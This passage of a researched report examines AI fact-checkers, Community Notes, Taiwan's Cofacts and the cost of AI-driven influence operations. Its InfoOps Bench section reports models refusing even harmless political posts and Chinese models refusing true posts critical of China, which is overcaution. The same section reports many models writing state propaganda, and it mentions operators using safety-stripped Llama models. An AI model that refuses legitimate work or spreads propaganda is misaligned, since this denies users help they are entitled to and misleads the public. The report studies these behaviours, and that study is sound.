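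Only 33% of people who use chatbots for news said they asked one to assess how reliable a news source was. This use ranked high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. So demand for checking may be strongest in some of the places where chatbots have the fewest independent sources to draw on.

### From having a tool to accepting its answer

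A checker helps a reader who has it, thinks to use it, does so before the claim has shaped their view, and accepts the answer. Many people don't meet all of these conditions.

Some provenance tools fail because there are usually no credentials to open. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that only 15 of 6,845 sampled images, or 0.22%, carried Content Credentials. Labels that identify AI-made content are only slightly more familiar. In Britain, 85% of adults supported such labels on online platforms but only 34% had ever seen one, according to Ofcom's *How can tech firms help users spot deepfakes?* (2025), a summary of research by the UK communications regulator. Simon reports that 24% of people across nine countries had seen one in the past week. Both figures cover AI labels in general. The share of people who recognise the Content Credentials icon is probably smaller, and the share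 who open it is probably smaller still.

People also overlook the tools they have. *Signals of Provenance* (2025) describes interviews with sighted and blind people about AI-generated media. When participants judged a post only by its content, such as a speaker's tone or visual cues, the interviewers had to nudge them to look at the labels, descriptions and comments.

Judging by Google's figures, few people check images for its watermark, SynthID. By May 2026, users had run 50 million checks in the Gemini app, according to IT Brief, while Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, or about one check for every 2,000 marked items. The comparison is crude because many marked images are never shared, and people also check images that have no watermark. Still, 50 million checks in about six months is fewer than 300,000 a day worldwide. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos,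 and audio* also gives a limit of about ten image checks in 24 hours, which someone who tried to check every picture in a feed could reach within minutes.

Download counts for verification apps and browser extensions would have the same weakness as the 51% figure for chatbots. They would measure how many people have a tool, not how many use it when they encounter a forgery.

Records of what people do on X are better evidence than surveys. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok between March and May 2025, just after X let users tag it in a conversation. Requests to verify something made up 17.8% of these, and general requests for information another 36.6%. Most users (76.8%) asked Grok only once, while 1.46% asked five or more times. The real share of one-time users is probably lower, because the researchers drew a random sample of Grok's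 replies, and someone who asked ten questions might appear in it once. Many people may also have been trying out a new feature. Even so, the figures suggest that checking had not become a habit.

People who asked Grok to verify a post did so a median of 6 hours after it appeared, later than for any other kind of request. A post has therefore often circulated for hours before a typical check, though the person asking may have only just seen it and not yet made up their mind. Grok usually answered in under three minutes.

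Grok's answers are public, so one person's question could protect others, but most answers get few views. The median reply got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. If 100 readers asked Grok about the heating letter and each answer got 44 views, the total would be 4,400 views, compared with 200,000 exposures to the letter. A few popular replies could raise that total considerably, since the median doesn't show how many views the most-viewed replies get.

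Simon reports that 75% of people who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers, although only 21% said they used it because it was more reliable than other sources. The main reason, given by 64%, was speed and ease. American users are less sure. In an earlier Pew Research Center survey, a third of people who got news from chatbots found it difficult to tell what was true, 24% found it easy, and 42% weren't sure.

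Across 27 markets, nearly half of the people who used chatbots for news said they always or often clicked through to the original source. They made up 4% of all respondents, while 9% used chatbots for news. Among those who clicked, 44% wanted to verify facts and 43% wanted to check the source, according to The Decoder. These figures are self-reported, and the Reuters Institute warns that respondents may give the answer that makes them look good.

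### The effect on a whole population

In the earlier formula, influence falls by coverage times tool effect. If 10% of people use chatbots for news and 33% of those ask about the reliability of sources, as the surveys found, about 3.3% of the population uses an AI checker roughly as intended. Suppose, generously, that they check everything they see from an operation, and that each check cuts the shift in belief by 48%, the reduction Orchinik and Rand measured for a warning before a conversation with a persuasive chatbot.

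0.10 × 0.33 × 0.48 ≈ 0.016

The operation loses about 1.6% of its influence, and the operator needs about 1.6% more exposures to recover it. For the heating letter, that is about 3,200 exposures on top of the original 200,000.

If protection were instead on by default and worked in 90% of exposures, with the same 48% effect, influence would fall by about 43%. To have the same influence, the operator would need 1.76 times as many exposures, or about 152,000 more for the letter.

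| Who has protection | Coverage | Fall in influence | Extra exposures the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 3.3%, checking one exposure in ten | 0.33% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| The 3.3%, checking every exposure | 3.3% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| The 18% who ask AI factual questions each week, checking every exposure | 18% | 8.6% | 9.5% |
| The 51% who use a chatbot each week, checking every exposure | 51% | 24% | 32% |
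| Nearly everyone, by default | 90% | 43% | 76% |

The 1.6% rests on several assumptions, and the most doubtful is that people check everything. The survey found that a third of these users ask about sources, but it didn't measure how often, so someone who asks once a week would count as checking everything. If they checked one exposure in ten, the operator would need only about 320 more exposures for the letter.

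The 48% figure is also borrowed from experiments on political attitudes. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. An AI checker that produced solid evidence of a forgery might do better than 48%, and one that had found only the *Harbour Courier* might do harm. The figure is an average over everyone who saw the warning, including those who ignored it, so it needs no further reduction for people who reject the checker's answer. However, the calculation assumes that every check happens before the reader forms a view.

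Other simplifications make the estimate too low. It includes only people who ask about a source's reliability, but some of the 42% who ask chatbots follow-up questions about the news are presumably checking claims too. It also leaves out people who are protected indirectly, for instance because a friend checked the letter and decided not to share it.

The last assumptions are that the operator carries on as before and doesn't seek out people who never check, that each extra exposure has as much effect as the earlier ones, and that the 3.3% see as much of the operation's content as everyone else and are just as easy to persuade.

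None of these corrections is likely to bring the result close to 43%. Even if the checks worked perfectly, 3.3% coverage could remove only 3.3% of the influence. The reduction is slightly larger in the youngest group, at 2.7% if a third of its chatbot news users also check sources, compared with 0.8% in the oldest group.

### If the users were already hard to persuade

People who check claims may well already be harder to persuade than others. The Reuters Institute cites research in which people who relied on news media became better informed and, in some cases, more resilient to misinformation. People at the political extremes also use chatbots for news more than average, and they have probably settled on their views.

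Let k be the shift in belief of protected people, before any tool, as a multiple of everyone else's. If they receive a share c of all exposures, they account for this share of the operation's influence:

ck / (ck + 1 − c)

Multiplying that share by the tool effect gives the fall in influence.

| Persuadability of protected people compared with others (k) | Fall with 3.3% coverage | Fall with 90% coverage |
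|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.4% | 33% |
| Half | 0.8% | 39% |
| The same | 1.6% | 43% |
| Double | 3.1% | 45% |

If users are half as persuadable as other people, the opt-in tool loses half of its already small effect. Protection that covers 90% of exposures loses only about a tenth of its effect, because it also reaches most of the persuadable people.

Keen news readers probably see more political content than average, which works in the other direction. A group that saw twice as many of an operation's posts but was half as persuadable would add about as much to the operation's influence as an average group of the same size. The survey evidence doesn't show which difference is larger.

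### Raising coverage

Coverage of 90% is about 27 times coverage of 3.3%, so a default tool can be much weaker than an opt-in one and still protect people as well. An automatic warning at 90% of exposures would need to reduce the shift in belief by less than 2% to match the opt-in result. If it reduced the shift by 20%, it would cut the operation's influence by 18%.

Making checks quicker is a smaller step. When Kohli and Richardson announced SynthID checks in 2025, people had to upload an image to Gemini and ask about it, but phone users can now start a check with tools such as Circle to Search. This should encourage people who already have doubts, but a reader who finds the heating letter plausible has no reason to check it. If easier checks tripled coverage from 3.3% to about 10%, influence would still fall by only 4.8%.

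Search engines show how much further a tool can spread when it is on by default. In Simon's survey, 57% of people had seen or engaged with an AI-generated answer in search results in the past week, compared with 9% who used AI for news. They didn't have to install or choose anything, but they did have to search, and most people who scroll past the letter won't. Google also switches its AI summaries off for some queries about breaking news and shows original reporting instead. That is probably wise, since a search can find so little in a forgery's first hours, but it means the summaries are often missing when a new forgery is spreading fastest.

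A warning inside a chatbot can reach everyone who uses that chatbot. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed a chatbot's persuasive purpose, the estimated effect was protective for all 60 policy issues they tested, so the protection doesn't seem to depend on the subject. A company could therefore show the same general warning before every political conversation. However, the warning would not help people who see the heating letter in a feed.

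Defaults would matter most in feeds, but the 90% is also hardest to reach there. To reach it, a platform would have to recognise nearly all of the operation's posts or put a warning on almost everything. Platforms label AI content inconsistently even when it carries a readable mark, and people would soon stop noticing a warning that appeared on every post.

A British trial suggests that people may also disregard automatic labels. In Ofcom's *Helping Users to Assess Content Online* (2026), 6,000 adults judged 15 posts in a simulated feed, five of them false. Some saw labels on the false posts saying that fact-checkers or an AI had flagged them as fake. Others took a short quiz beforehand on how to spot false content, and some also got a reminder halfway through. The quiz improved people's judgment more than the labels did, even though the labels identified which posts were false. Combining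 the quiz, the reminder and a fact-checker's label worked best, raising the accuracy score for false posts by about 19% compared with no help. None of the measures made people significantly worse at judging true posts.

The 19% measures accuracy rather than a shift in belief, so it can't go into the formula as a tool effect. The trial was also easier than a real feed, because Ofcom asked participants whether each post was true, paid them for correct answers, and labelled every false post they saw. The trial is still evidence against the idea that a platform could get most of the benefit from labels alone. A default quiz would reach more people than an optional one, though many would presumably click through it as they do with terms and conditions.

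Tools that are on by default also reach people who don't want them. According to the Reuters Institute, 44% of chatbot users trust the news they get from chatbots, but only 17% of non-users would. An AI checker could therefore have a smaller effect as it spreads to everyone else than it had among volunteers.

Wider coverage spreads a tool's errors as well as its protection. If an operator or owner corrupted an opt-in checker badly enough to give it a tool effect of −0.5, the checker would raise an operation's influence by less than 2% at 3.3% coverage. A default tool covering 90% of exposures would raise it by 9% with a tool effect of only −0.1. False alarms, such as those the wardens raised in the laboratory, also matter more when coverage is wider.

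### Who sets the defaults

For now, companies mostly decide whether users see labels on AI-generated content. In February 2026, Young and colleagues posted the same AI-generated image, with Content Credentials, on several platforms. LinkedIn displayed the credentials icon automatically. On Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the label in their examples appeared only after the person posting had opted in. That suits people who want to disclose their use of AI, but the contractor behind the heating letter would leave the option off.

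The companies' choices affect their own revenue and costs. A prompt that makes people pause before sharing may reduce the activity that a platform sells to advertisers, and every extra AI check costs money. Google's daily limit may be reasonable for a free service, but it means Google decides how much checking each person can do.

So far, regulators have mainly recommended what platforms should offer. Ofcom says platforms should avoid leaving users to identify deepfakes on their own, but its paper on labels and watermarks sets no new rules. According to the law firm Wiggin, Ofcom's wider advice includes watermarks, AI labels and features that prompt people to question whether information is accurate. Its advice on strong default settings concerns children's accounts. California will go further in January 2027 by legally requiring large platforms to provide one kind of notice, though only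 about where a file came from.

A legal duty to warn people about false claims would raise coverage much more, but someone would have to decide which claims deserve a warning. A government with that power could attach warnings to its critics' claims. The law could limit this danger by requiring platforms to turn some protection on by default while letting each user turn it off or choose another supplier. Most people would probably keep the default supplier, so whoever chose it would still have a good deal of power.

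## Checking together: Community Notes and Taiwan's Cofacts

A check that others can reuse protects far more people than a chatbot's private answer, which helps only the person who asked. If 20 readers check the heating letter privately, they cover 20 of its 200,000 exposures, or 0.01%. If one of them gets a correction placed under the town councillor's post before another 5,000 people see it, that single check covers 2.5%, which is 250 times as many exposures with no increase in the number of people using a tool.

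Community Notes and Cofacts both reuse fact-checks. Community Notes shows corrections written by users under public posts on X. Cofacts, a volunteer project in Taiwan, stores answers to suspicious messages and automatically sends them to anyone who later forwards it the same message.

### How Community Notes chooses a note

Contributors on X write a sentence or two of context, usually with a link, and other contributors rate it helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Under a simple majority vote, the larger political camp could decide which notes appear. X instead looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the method under the system's original name. It predicts how rater u will rate note n:

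predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the average rating across all raters and notes;
- iᵤ is the rater's leniency, or tendency to call notes helpful;
- iₙ is the note's general helpfulness, which decides whether X shows it;
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

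The software estimates these values from the ratings alone, so nobody has to label contributors as left-wing or right-wing. X shows a note if iₙ reaches 0.40 and the note passes further checks.

Suppose μ is 0.4, and 100 equally lenient contributors (iᵤ = 0) rate two notes on the heating letter. Ninety contributors support the government (fᵤ = +1) and ten oppose it (fᵤ = −1).

| Note | Supporters who find it helpful | Opponents who find it helpful | Viewpoint (fₙ) | Helpfulness (iₙ) |
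|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The ministry says it did not send this letter", with a link | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "More lies from people who would abandon our neighbours" | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Each note has 90 helpful ratings, but X would show only the one with the link. That note has a helpfulness score of 0.5, so its predicted rating is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 for everyone, which matches the 90% approval in both camps. For the angry note, the predicted rating is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for supporters and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for opponents. Shared viewpoint explains most of the angry note's support, so its helpfulness score is only 0.1.

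The real system also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that this has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. The note with the link would therefore need 36 ratings, at the same level of approval, to reach 0.40. This adjustment makes it harder for a few friends to get a note accepted, but it also delays good notes.

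Another limitation is that X places every contributor on a single scale with two camps (*Two Fault Lines*, 2026). If the government's supporters and opponents were each divided over a war in a neighboring country, the algorithm could wrongly count agreement among people who share a view of the war as broad agreement.

### Less sharing, but often too late

Notes reduce sharing once they appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62%. The second study also found that notes roughly doubled the odds that users deleted their misleading posts. These results concern sharing, so in the earlier model notes mostly lower the number of later exposures. The results don't show how much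 a note changes the mind of someone who reads it.

However, Laprevotte reports that X shows only 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Professional fact-checkers were slower in the 2022 American midterms, taking a median of four days. But in earlier research that Laprevotte cites, about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened by the time its note became visible.

If a note halves the remaining 20%, it prevents about 10% of the total. Laprevotte also cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never display one. If notes help only the other 9%, they prevent roughly 1% of engagement across all the posts that contributors tried to correct. The real figure would be higher if popular posts are more likely to get a note, as they may be. Still, research on the gradual introduction of Community Notes found only a limited effect on overall engagement with misinformation,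 and Wack and Warren found notes on only 3.3% of the posts that users had asked Grok about.

Many good notes don't get enough ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had passed every core test except the helpfulness threshold. A third of them had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among the older notes in this group, 44% got no further ratings from established raters after their first day.

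Laprevotte proposes showing a note once its ratings are stronger, on several measures, than those of earlier notes that X has already shown. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published 35,945 that X had not. Recruited raters found these about as helpful as the notes that only X's system had published. When both systems published a note, the new rule was typically about 54 minutes faster. That is a small gain against a delay of 26 hours, because someone still has to write the note and others have to rate it.

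### AI writers and human raters

AI can speed up the writing of notes. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers connect AI programs that propose notes, while people still decide which ones appear. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) had proposed this division of labour a few months earlier. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, report that X showed 86% more notes per day a year after the change. This is a before-and-after comparison, so AI may not account for the whole rise.

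X's own AI writer, which uses Grok, wrote 41% of proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those that X showed, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. It needs fewer ratings because it avoids posts that are unlikely to get a note and deletes its own notes when the first ratings are poor. On 42% of the posts with a visible note, no human had proposed one.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) report an outside test in which they ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. X supplied posts that users had flagged as possibly misleading, and Grok searched the web and X for evidence. Another model, GPT-5-mini, rejected 29% of the posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and 7% because there was too little evidence, then wrote notes for the rest. Software checked the notes' links, length and quality before submitting them.

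The AI writer published 1,614 notes, all labeled as AI-written. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Share that X showed | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Share that X classed as unhelpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Average helpfulness score when the same people rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |
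| Favourable ratings that praised the sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unfavourable ratings that called the note unnecessary | 36.6% | 25.7% |

X showed a smaller share of AI notes than of human notes, probably because the AI notes tended to arrive later and so collected fewer ratings. The AI writer could start only after enough users had flagged a post, whereas people could write immediately. When Li and Bakker compared individual ratings, the AI notes did better, by about ten percentage points among raters near the political centre. The advantage shrank towards both extremes, especially on the right. It was also modest among people who rated both an AI and a human note on the same post. They rated the two equally 71% of the time and preferred the AI note in 54% of the remaining cases.

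The AI writer sometimes took jokes, satire or opinions literally and corrected posts that didn't need correcting. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where AI checkers also struggle. Li and Bakker think people are better at handling new situations, obscure subjects and posts that depend on cultural context. The heating letter would be new and obscure in its first hour, so an AI writer would face the same data void as any chatbot, but a local contributor could phone the ministry.

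People also still have to rate the notes, and AI has made this a bigger constraint. Programs can propose as many notes as X allows, but the contributors who rate them are volunteers with limited time. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than the ten ratings a note needs in practice before X will show it.

### Cofacts and messages in private chats

Community Notes doesn't cover family group chats, where much of Taiwan's misinformation circulates. About 22 million of Taiwan's 23.4 million people reportedly use the messaging app LINE. Volunteers from g0v, a group that builds software for public use, started Cofacts in 2016 to deal with rumors on LINE. According to bpb's *A helpful bot*, its first target was a wave of anti-LGBTQ+ messages, so Cofacts was not originally a defense against China.

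A LINE user who doubts a message can forward it to the Cofacts bot. The bot searches a database of earlier messages and, if it finds a match, sends back the existing answer within seconds. The user can post that answer in the chat where the message appeared, as Taiwan Insight's *The Bot Fighting Disinformation* (2022) describes. If there is no match, the user can submit the message for volunteers to check. Anyone can register as a volunteer, and several people can answer the same message and rate one another's answers.

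Cofacts can show readers an AI analysis while a message waits for a volunteer's reply. For one unanswered message from February 2026, the analysis advised readers to check the date and consider whether the source was reliable. It gave no verdict, which is sensible when nobody has investigated but doesn't help a reader much.

In *Unraveling the Potential of Crowds*, Zhao and Naaman (2023) compared Cofacts with two professional fact-checking sites. By July 2021, Cofacts had received more than 60,000 requests and more than 55,000 answers. Its volunteers took a median of 17 minutes to answer when professionals had already checked a story, and about 12 hours longer when professionals never covered it. The volunteers were first in 754 of the 879 cases where both groups eventually checked a new story.

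Volunteers were this fast partly because they often answered repeated questions by linking to an article that professionals had already written. The figures also exclude requests that nobody answered. About 44% of all the answers Cofacts had received came more than a day after the request.

The volunteers seem accurate, although their rate of agreement with the professionals overstates this. Their verdicts matched in 98.8% of 321 comparable cases, but the professionals had rated 309 of those claims false, so a volunteer who always answered "false" would have agreed with them 96.3% of the time. A better sign is that 22% of all Cofacts replies said a message contained correct information, whereas 8% of professional verdicts in Wack and Warren's international sample were "true". Cofacts users are therefore less likely to see only debunkings.

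Zhao and Naaman asked native speakers to rate the answers without telling them who had written each one, and the volunteers' answers were rated nearly as persuasive as the professionals'. This suggests Cofacts could have a similar effect on belief, but the study didn't measure whether the answers changed what people believed, so it doesn't provide an estimate of the tool's effect for the model.

Coverage is equally uncertain. Someone must forward a message to the bot before it can help, and the bot's answer reaches the rest of the group only if that person posts it there. If one member of a 50-person chat posts the answer, one request can benefit as many as 50 people. But nobody outside LINE can easily count how often people share answers this way.

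LINE also runs its own checking account, which uses work by Cofacts and professional organisations. More than 810,000 people, about 3.7% of LINE's users in Taiwan, had sent it questionable information over more than five years to October 2024, according to LY Corporation's *How Accurate Is This Information?* (2025). Adoption is low even in a country known for these tools, so any large effect would have to come from people passing on the answers.

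### Taiwan's other defenses

Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted more than 2.5 million pieces of disputed or false information from China in the first nine months of 2026, a rise of about 48% (Lee, 2026, *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections*). That averages about 64,000 a week. Cofacts was receiving about 250 new messages a week in April 2025 (Chen, 2026, *Exploring digital solidarity economy in false information management*). The comparison exaggerates the gap if the bureau counts many copies of the same item, because Cofacts needs only one answer for all of them.

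Much of the campaign would never reach Cofacts, because posts such as cat pictures give LINE users no suspicious claim to forward. After Taiwan's local elections on November 28, 2026, three civic groups published their first findings on Chinese interference. They described accounts that posed as Taiwanese citizens, and Facebook pages that attracted followers with pets and travel before turning to politics, according to Radio Free Asia's *AI假账号、政治迷因、广告投放 中国介入台湾地方选举多管齐下* (2026). Account management and advertising payment records linked some of them to China.

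Other defenses are better suited to this. The government identified nearly 2,700 suspected Chinese accounts on Threads and reported them to Meta in the weeks before the vote, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026). Taiwan also has professional fact-checkers. When President Lai proposed restoring military trials in March 2025, rumours spread that soldiers could spend more than seven years in prison for stealing breakfast. The Taiwan FactCheck Center published several checks and a longer explanation of what the proposal would mean, according to its *2025 in Review*.

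Taiwanese people may also be more suspicious of such material because the threat from China is familiar. If Taiwan has resisted Chinese influence well, its government, professional fact-checkers, civic groups and public awareness could all be part of the reason. Without a comparable Taiwan that lacked Cofacts, no one can tell from the country's experience how much difference the bot made.

Election results wouldn't settle the question either, because disinformation can also erode trust in democracy, as experts point out in Chew's *Tackling doubt and distrust* (2026). Taiwan offers stronger evidence that volunteers can keep a shared checking service running for years than that such a service can defeat a state campaign.

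### Requests as an early warning

Users' requests for fact-checks can be useful even before anyone has a good answer. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, runs a public tracker of the posts with the most English-language requests for a Grok fact-check. For each post, it shows the number of requests, Grok's typical verdict and whether contributors have proposed or attached a Community Note. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) argues that a burst of requests is a good sign that a post contains viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim.

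The ministry's press office could use such a tracker. If 100 people asked Grok about the heating letter in the first hour after it appeared, the office might learn of the forgery that morning instead of the next day. Chatbots and note writers could then cite the office's denial.

X already uses requests in a similar way. Miller and colleagues explain that a single question to Grok can put a post into the largest feed that AI note writers receive. The median post in that feed was about three hours old, and a tenth were no more than nine minutes old. The smallest feed requires stronger signals from users, and its median post was about ten hours old, so waiting for more evidence of doubt adds several hours.

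The signal is noisy. Grok rated about half of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample true, so a rush of questions shows that people are unsure about a post, not that it is false. An operator could also have its accounts question genuine news to waste fact-checkers' time. A plausible forgery that nobody doubts would produce no requests.

*The Evolution of Rumors on a Closed Platform during COVID-19* (2021) analysed 210,221 suspicious messages that LINE users in Taiwan forwarded to one fact-checking bot in the first seven months of 2020. Without these submissions, researchers could have seen most of the messages only by reading people's private chats.

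### Who controls the shared checks

Shared checks give an operator a more valuable target, because blocking one correction affects everyone who would have seen it. The contractor only has to keep the note about the heating letter below the display threshold until most people have seen the post, without getting a false note displayed. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated minority of 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes.

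Coordinated raters might also promote bad notes. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) found that small coordinated groups could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-scoring notes over the display threshold. They tested only the core algorithm, without X's existing defenses against coordinated rating, so the real risk was probably lower, and X has since added protections. Most of the researchers work on Community Notes. Mantzarlis reports that Indicator's data helped expose one real case in which the rating process was subverted. Meta uses a similar system and shows about 6% of proposed notes. According to Laprevotte, Meta considers the system too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries.

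Cofacts is more exposed in some ways because anyone can join anonymously and no editor approves answers in advance. It relies on other volunteers to notice and dispute bad answers. Chen reports that only about 12 volunteers answered messages in a typical week in 2025, so a dozen dishonest volunteers could equal them in number.

The small number of volunteers is a danger even without an attack. By 2021, one account had written about 48% of all Cofacts replies, and eight others had written another 33%. The service could slow down badly if a few people lost interest. The rate of answers fell towards the end of Zhao and Naaman's data, possibly because of Taiwan's first major Covid outbreak, but this doesn't establish a long-term decline. Cofacts depends on donations and occasional grants, though it sometimes offers small rewards to its most active volunteers.

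X has far more contributors, but it could also lose them. People whose first note appears publicly are much more likely to write again, according to research that Laprevotte cites, but most notes never appear. AI writers could discourage people further by writing notes before they do, or make rating more satisfying by proposing better notes. Li and Bakker leave open how AI writers affect human participation.

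Community Notes depends on X's owner. X publishes the algorithm and, after a delay, the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the calculations and detect some kinds of interference, but they can't stop the company from changing the rules or closing the system. The company's AI, Grok, also writes more than half of the notes that X shows. If Grok avoided a subject, raters would have fewer notes on it to choose from unless human writers and other companies' AI filled the gap.

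Cofacts lets anyone copy its code and data, and a Thai organisation, Opendream, already runs an adapted version. The shared code and data would help volunteers rebuild the service if its organisers gave up. But the bot reaches people through LINE, whose owner could cut off that access. Volunteers could then move the database to another app, but family chats would still be on LINE.

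## Unequal compute, data and coordination

About a dozen volunteers answer messages for Cofacts in a typical week. GoLaxy, a Beijing company whose leaked files describe AI-driven influence campaigns, has nearly 1,000 employees, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. Many of them presumably work on its older business, monitoring public opinion inside China, but a state that can hire such firms can still buy more computing power than volunteers can, collect more data about its targets and run many accounts from one place. Of these advantages, computing power is probably the least important.

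### The cost of a message and of a check

AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose the contractor behind the heating letter gives a model 500 tokens of instructions and gets back a 100-token comment. Since September 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek has charged 1 yuan per million input tokens and 4 yuan per million output tokens for its V4.1 Flash model outside peak hours, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). At 7 yuan to the dollar, the comment costs about a hundredth of a cent.

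A check costs more than the comment because the model has to search and read. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives GPT-6.2 Sol's price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, plus one cent per web search. If one search returns 8,000 tokens and the answer takes 400, the check costs 3 cents, or about 230 times as much as the comment. Even if the model were free, the search fee would be nearly 80 times the price of the comment.

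| Task | Cost at list prices |
|---|---|
| One comment on the heating letter | $0.00013 |
| All 400 comments | $0.05 |
| One check with a web search | $0.03 |
| 20,000 separate checks, covering a tenth of the letter's exposures | $600 |
| One day of 1,000 accounts posting 50 times each, with the model reading 10,000 tokens before every post | $74 |

The ratio of 230 to 1 makes the citizen's position look worse than it is. A service that stores and reuses its answers, as Cofacts does, could pay the 3 cents once instead of 20,000 times. If readers check separately, the main cost is their time, about 330 hours, worth about $5,000 at $15 an hour.

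The text is also a small part of the operator's costs. *Outsourcing Influence*, a study of Chinese propaganda contractors by Ohlberg (2026), reports that Western platforms' detection systems pushed the contractor GoLaxy away from bulk automation. Each of its fake personas now posts from one device with a stable internet address and keeps to one time zone, which makes the accounts harder to detect but harder to create in large numbers. The leaked files suggest that GoLaxy struggled to create such accounts on Facebook and was short of money.

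Both sides therefore run short of attention rather than computing power. Operators need people to look at their posts, and citizens need time to check them. Many operators fail to get that attention. In October 2022, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks, linked to China and Iran, that had targeted the American midterms. About 84% of their 705,864 tweets got no likes, according to DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*.

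### Better models for citizens

Citizens of most countries also have an advantage, because they can use a leading model openly, while an operator risks losing its account. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), the operators who criticised American data centers had to connect through VPNs, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. Other operators run open models on their own machines. The security intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) identified two versions of Meta's small Llama 3 model, with the safety training removed, that the Russian network CopyCop was probably using to write articles.

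Losing access to the best models doesn't seem to hurt operators much. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, had small models on ordinary hardware write political messages as invented personas. The messages were coherent, and their content depended more on the persona's design than on the choice of model. The Hackenburg experiments in Britain likewise found that a model's size mattered less for persuasion than its training and instructions.

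Some commercial models will also help with influence operations. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts supporting harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked outlets, excluding claims that a fact-check had found true. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 spread the claim, at its original strength or in a more harmful form, in 9% of responses. The figure was 44.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 66.6% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and over 90% for Ministral 14B, a model from the French company Mistral. The Ministral models often added invented details that made the claim more harmful.

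The prompts never mentioned propaganda or where the claim came from, so a model could refuse only by recognising the claim or by avoiding politics altogether. Several of the safer models avoided politics and refused to write even harmless political posts. When a claim was factually grounded but critical of China, compliance was 55 to 78 percentage points lower than for similar harmless claims in all but one of the Chinese-developed models. Such refusals can favour the operator, because a dissident using one of these models would get less help with a true post than an operator often gets with a false one.

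A better model is of limited help in checking the heating letter because, early on, it encounters the same data void as a weaker model. But it may be better at reporting that it has found nothing.

### What each side can see

Someone who posts a comment on X can see the replies to it, but an operator with 400 accounts can post 20 versions of a message, see which one people share, and use that version everywhere. The operator may also know a good deal about the readers it wants to reach.

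The GoLaxy files are the most detailed public evidence of such data collection. In April 2025, a colleague sent a link to the 399 pages to Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist at Vanderbilt University. Goldstein and Brett Benson, a political scientist also at Vanderbilt, have since published them as *The GoLaxy Documents*. The files describe software that collects social media posts, profiles the people who wrote them, and uses a language model to run invented personas suited to those people.

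GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and commentators, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). Its Taiwanese data covered more than 5,000 accounts. It also included maps of government institutions with their political leanings, attitude to China and GPS coordinates, according to Goldstein and Benson's essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025).

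GoLaxy denies the claims about its work, including that it supported activities in Hong Kong and Taiwan. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the government directly controls it, according to Defense One (2025). When *The New York Times* asked GoLaxy for comment, Goldstein and Benson saw pages disappear from its website, including a section on its relations with government.

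The files are better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to do than of what it had achieved. Benson found the personas' adaptability "spooky", and The Record described the system as already operational. Goldstein and Benson were more cautious in their essay, writing that active use seemed confined to the Indo-Pacific region. Ohlberg reports that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. GoLaxy also had reasons to exaggerate in its own documents, because it was selling to government departments.

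It is also unclear how much a profile helps. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that personalising an argument added little to its effect. But Quelle and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 did better than human debaters when it had basic demographic information about its opponent. Profiles are probably more useful for choosing whom to contact or harass than for wording the message. A list of 5,000 Taiwanese accounts would let an operator reserve its few convincing personas for people who matter to it.

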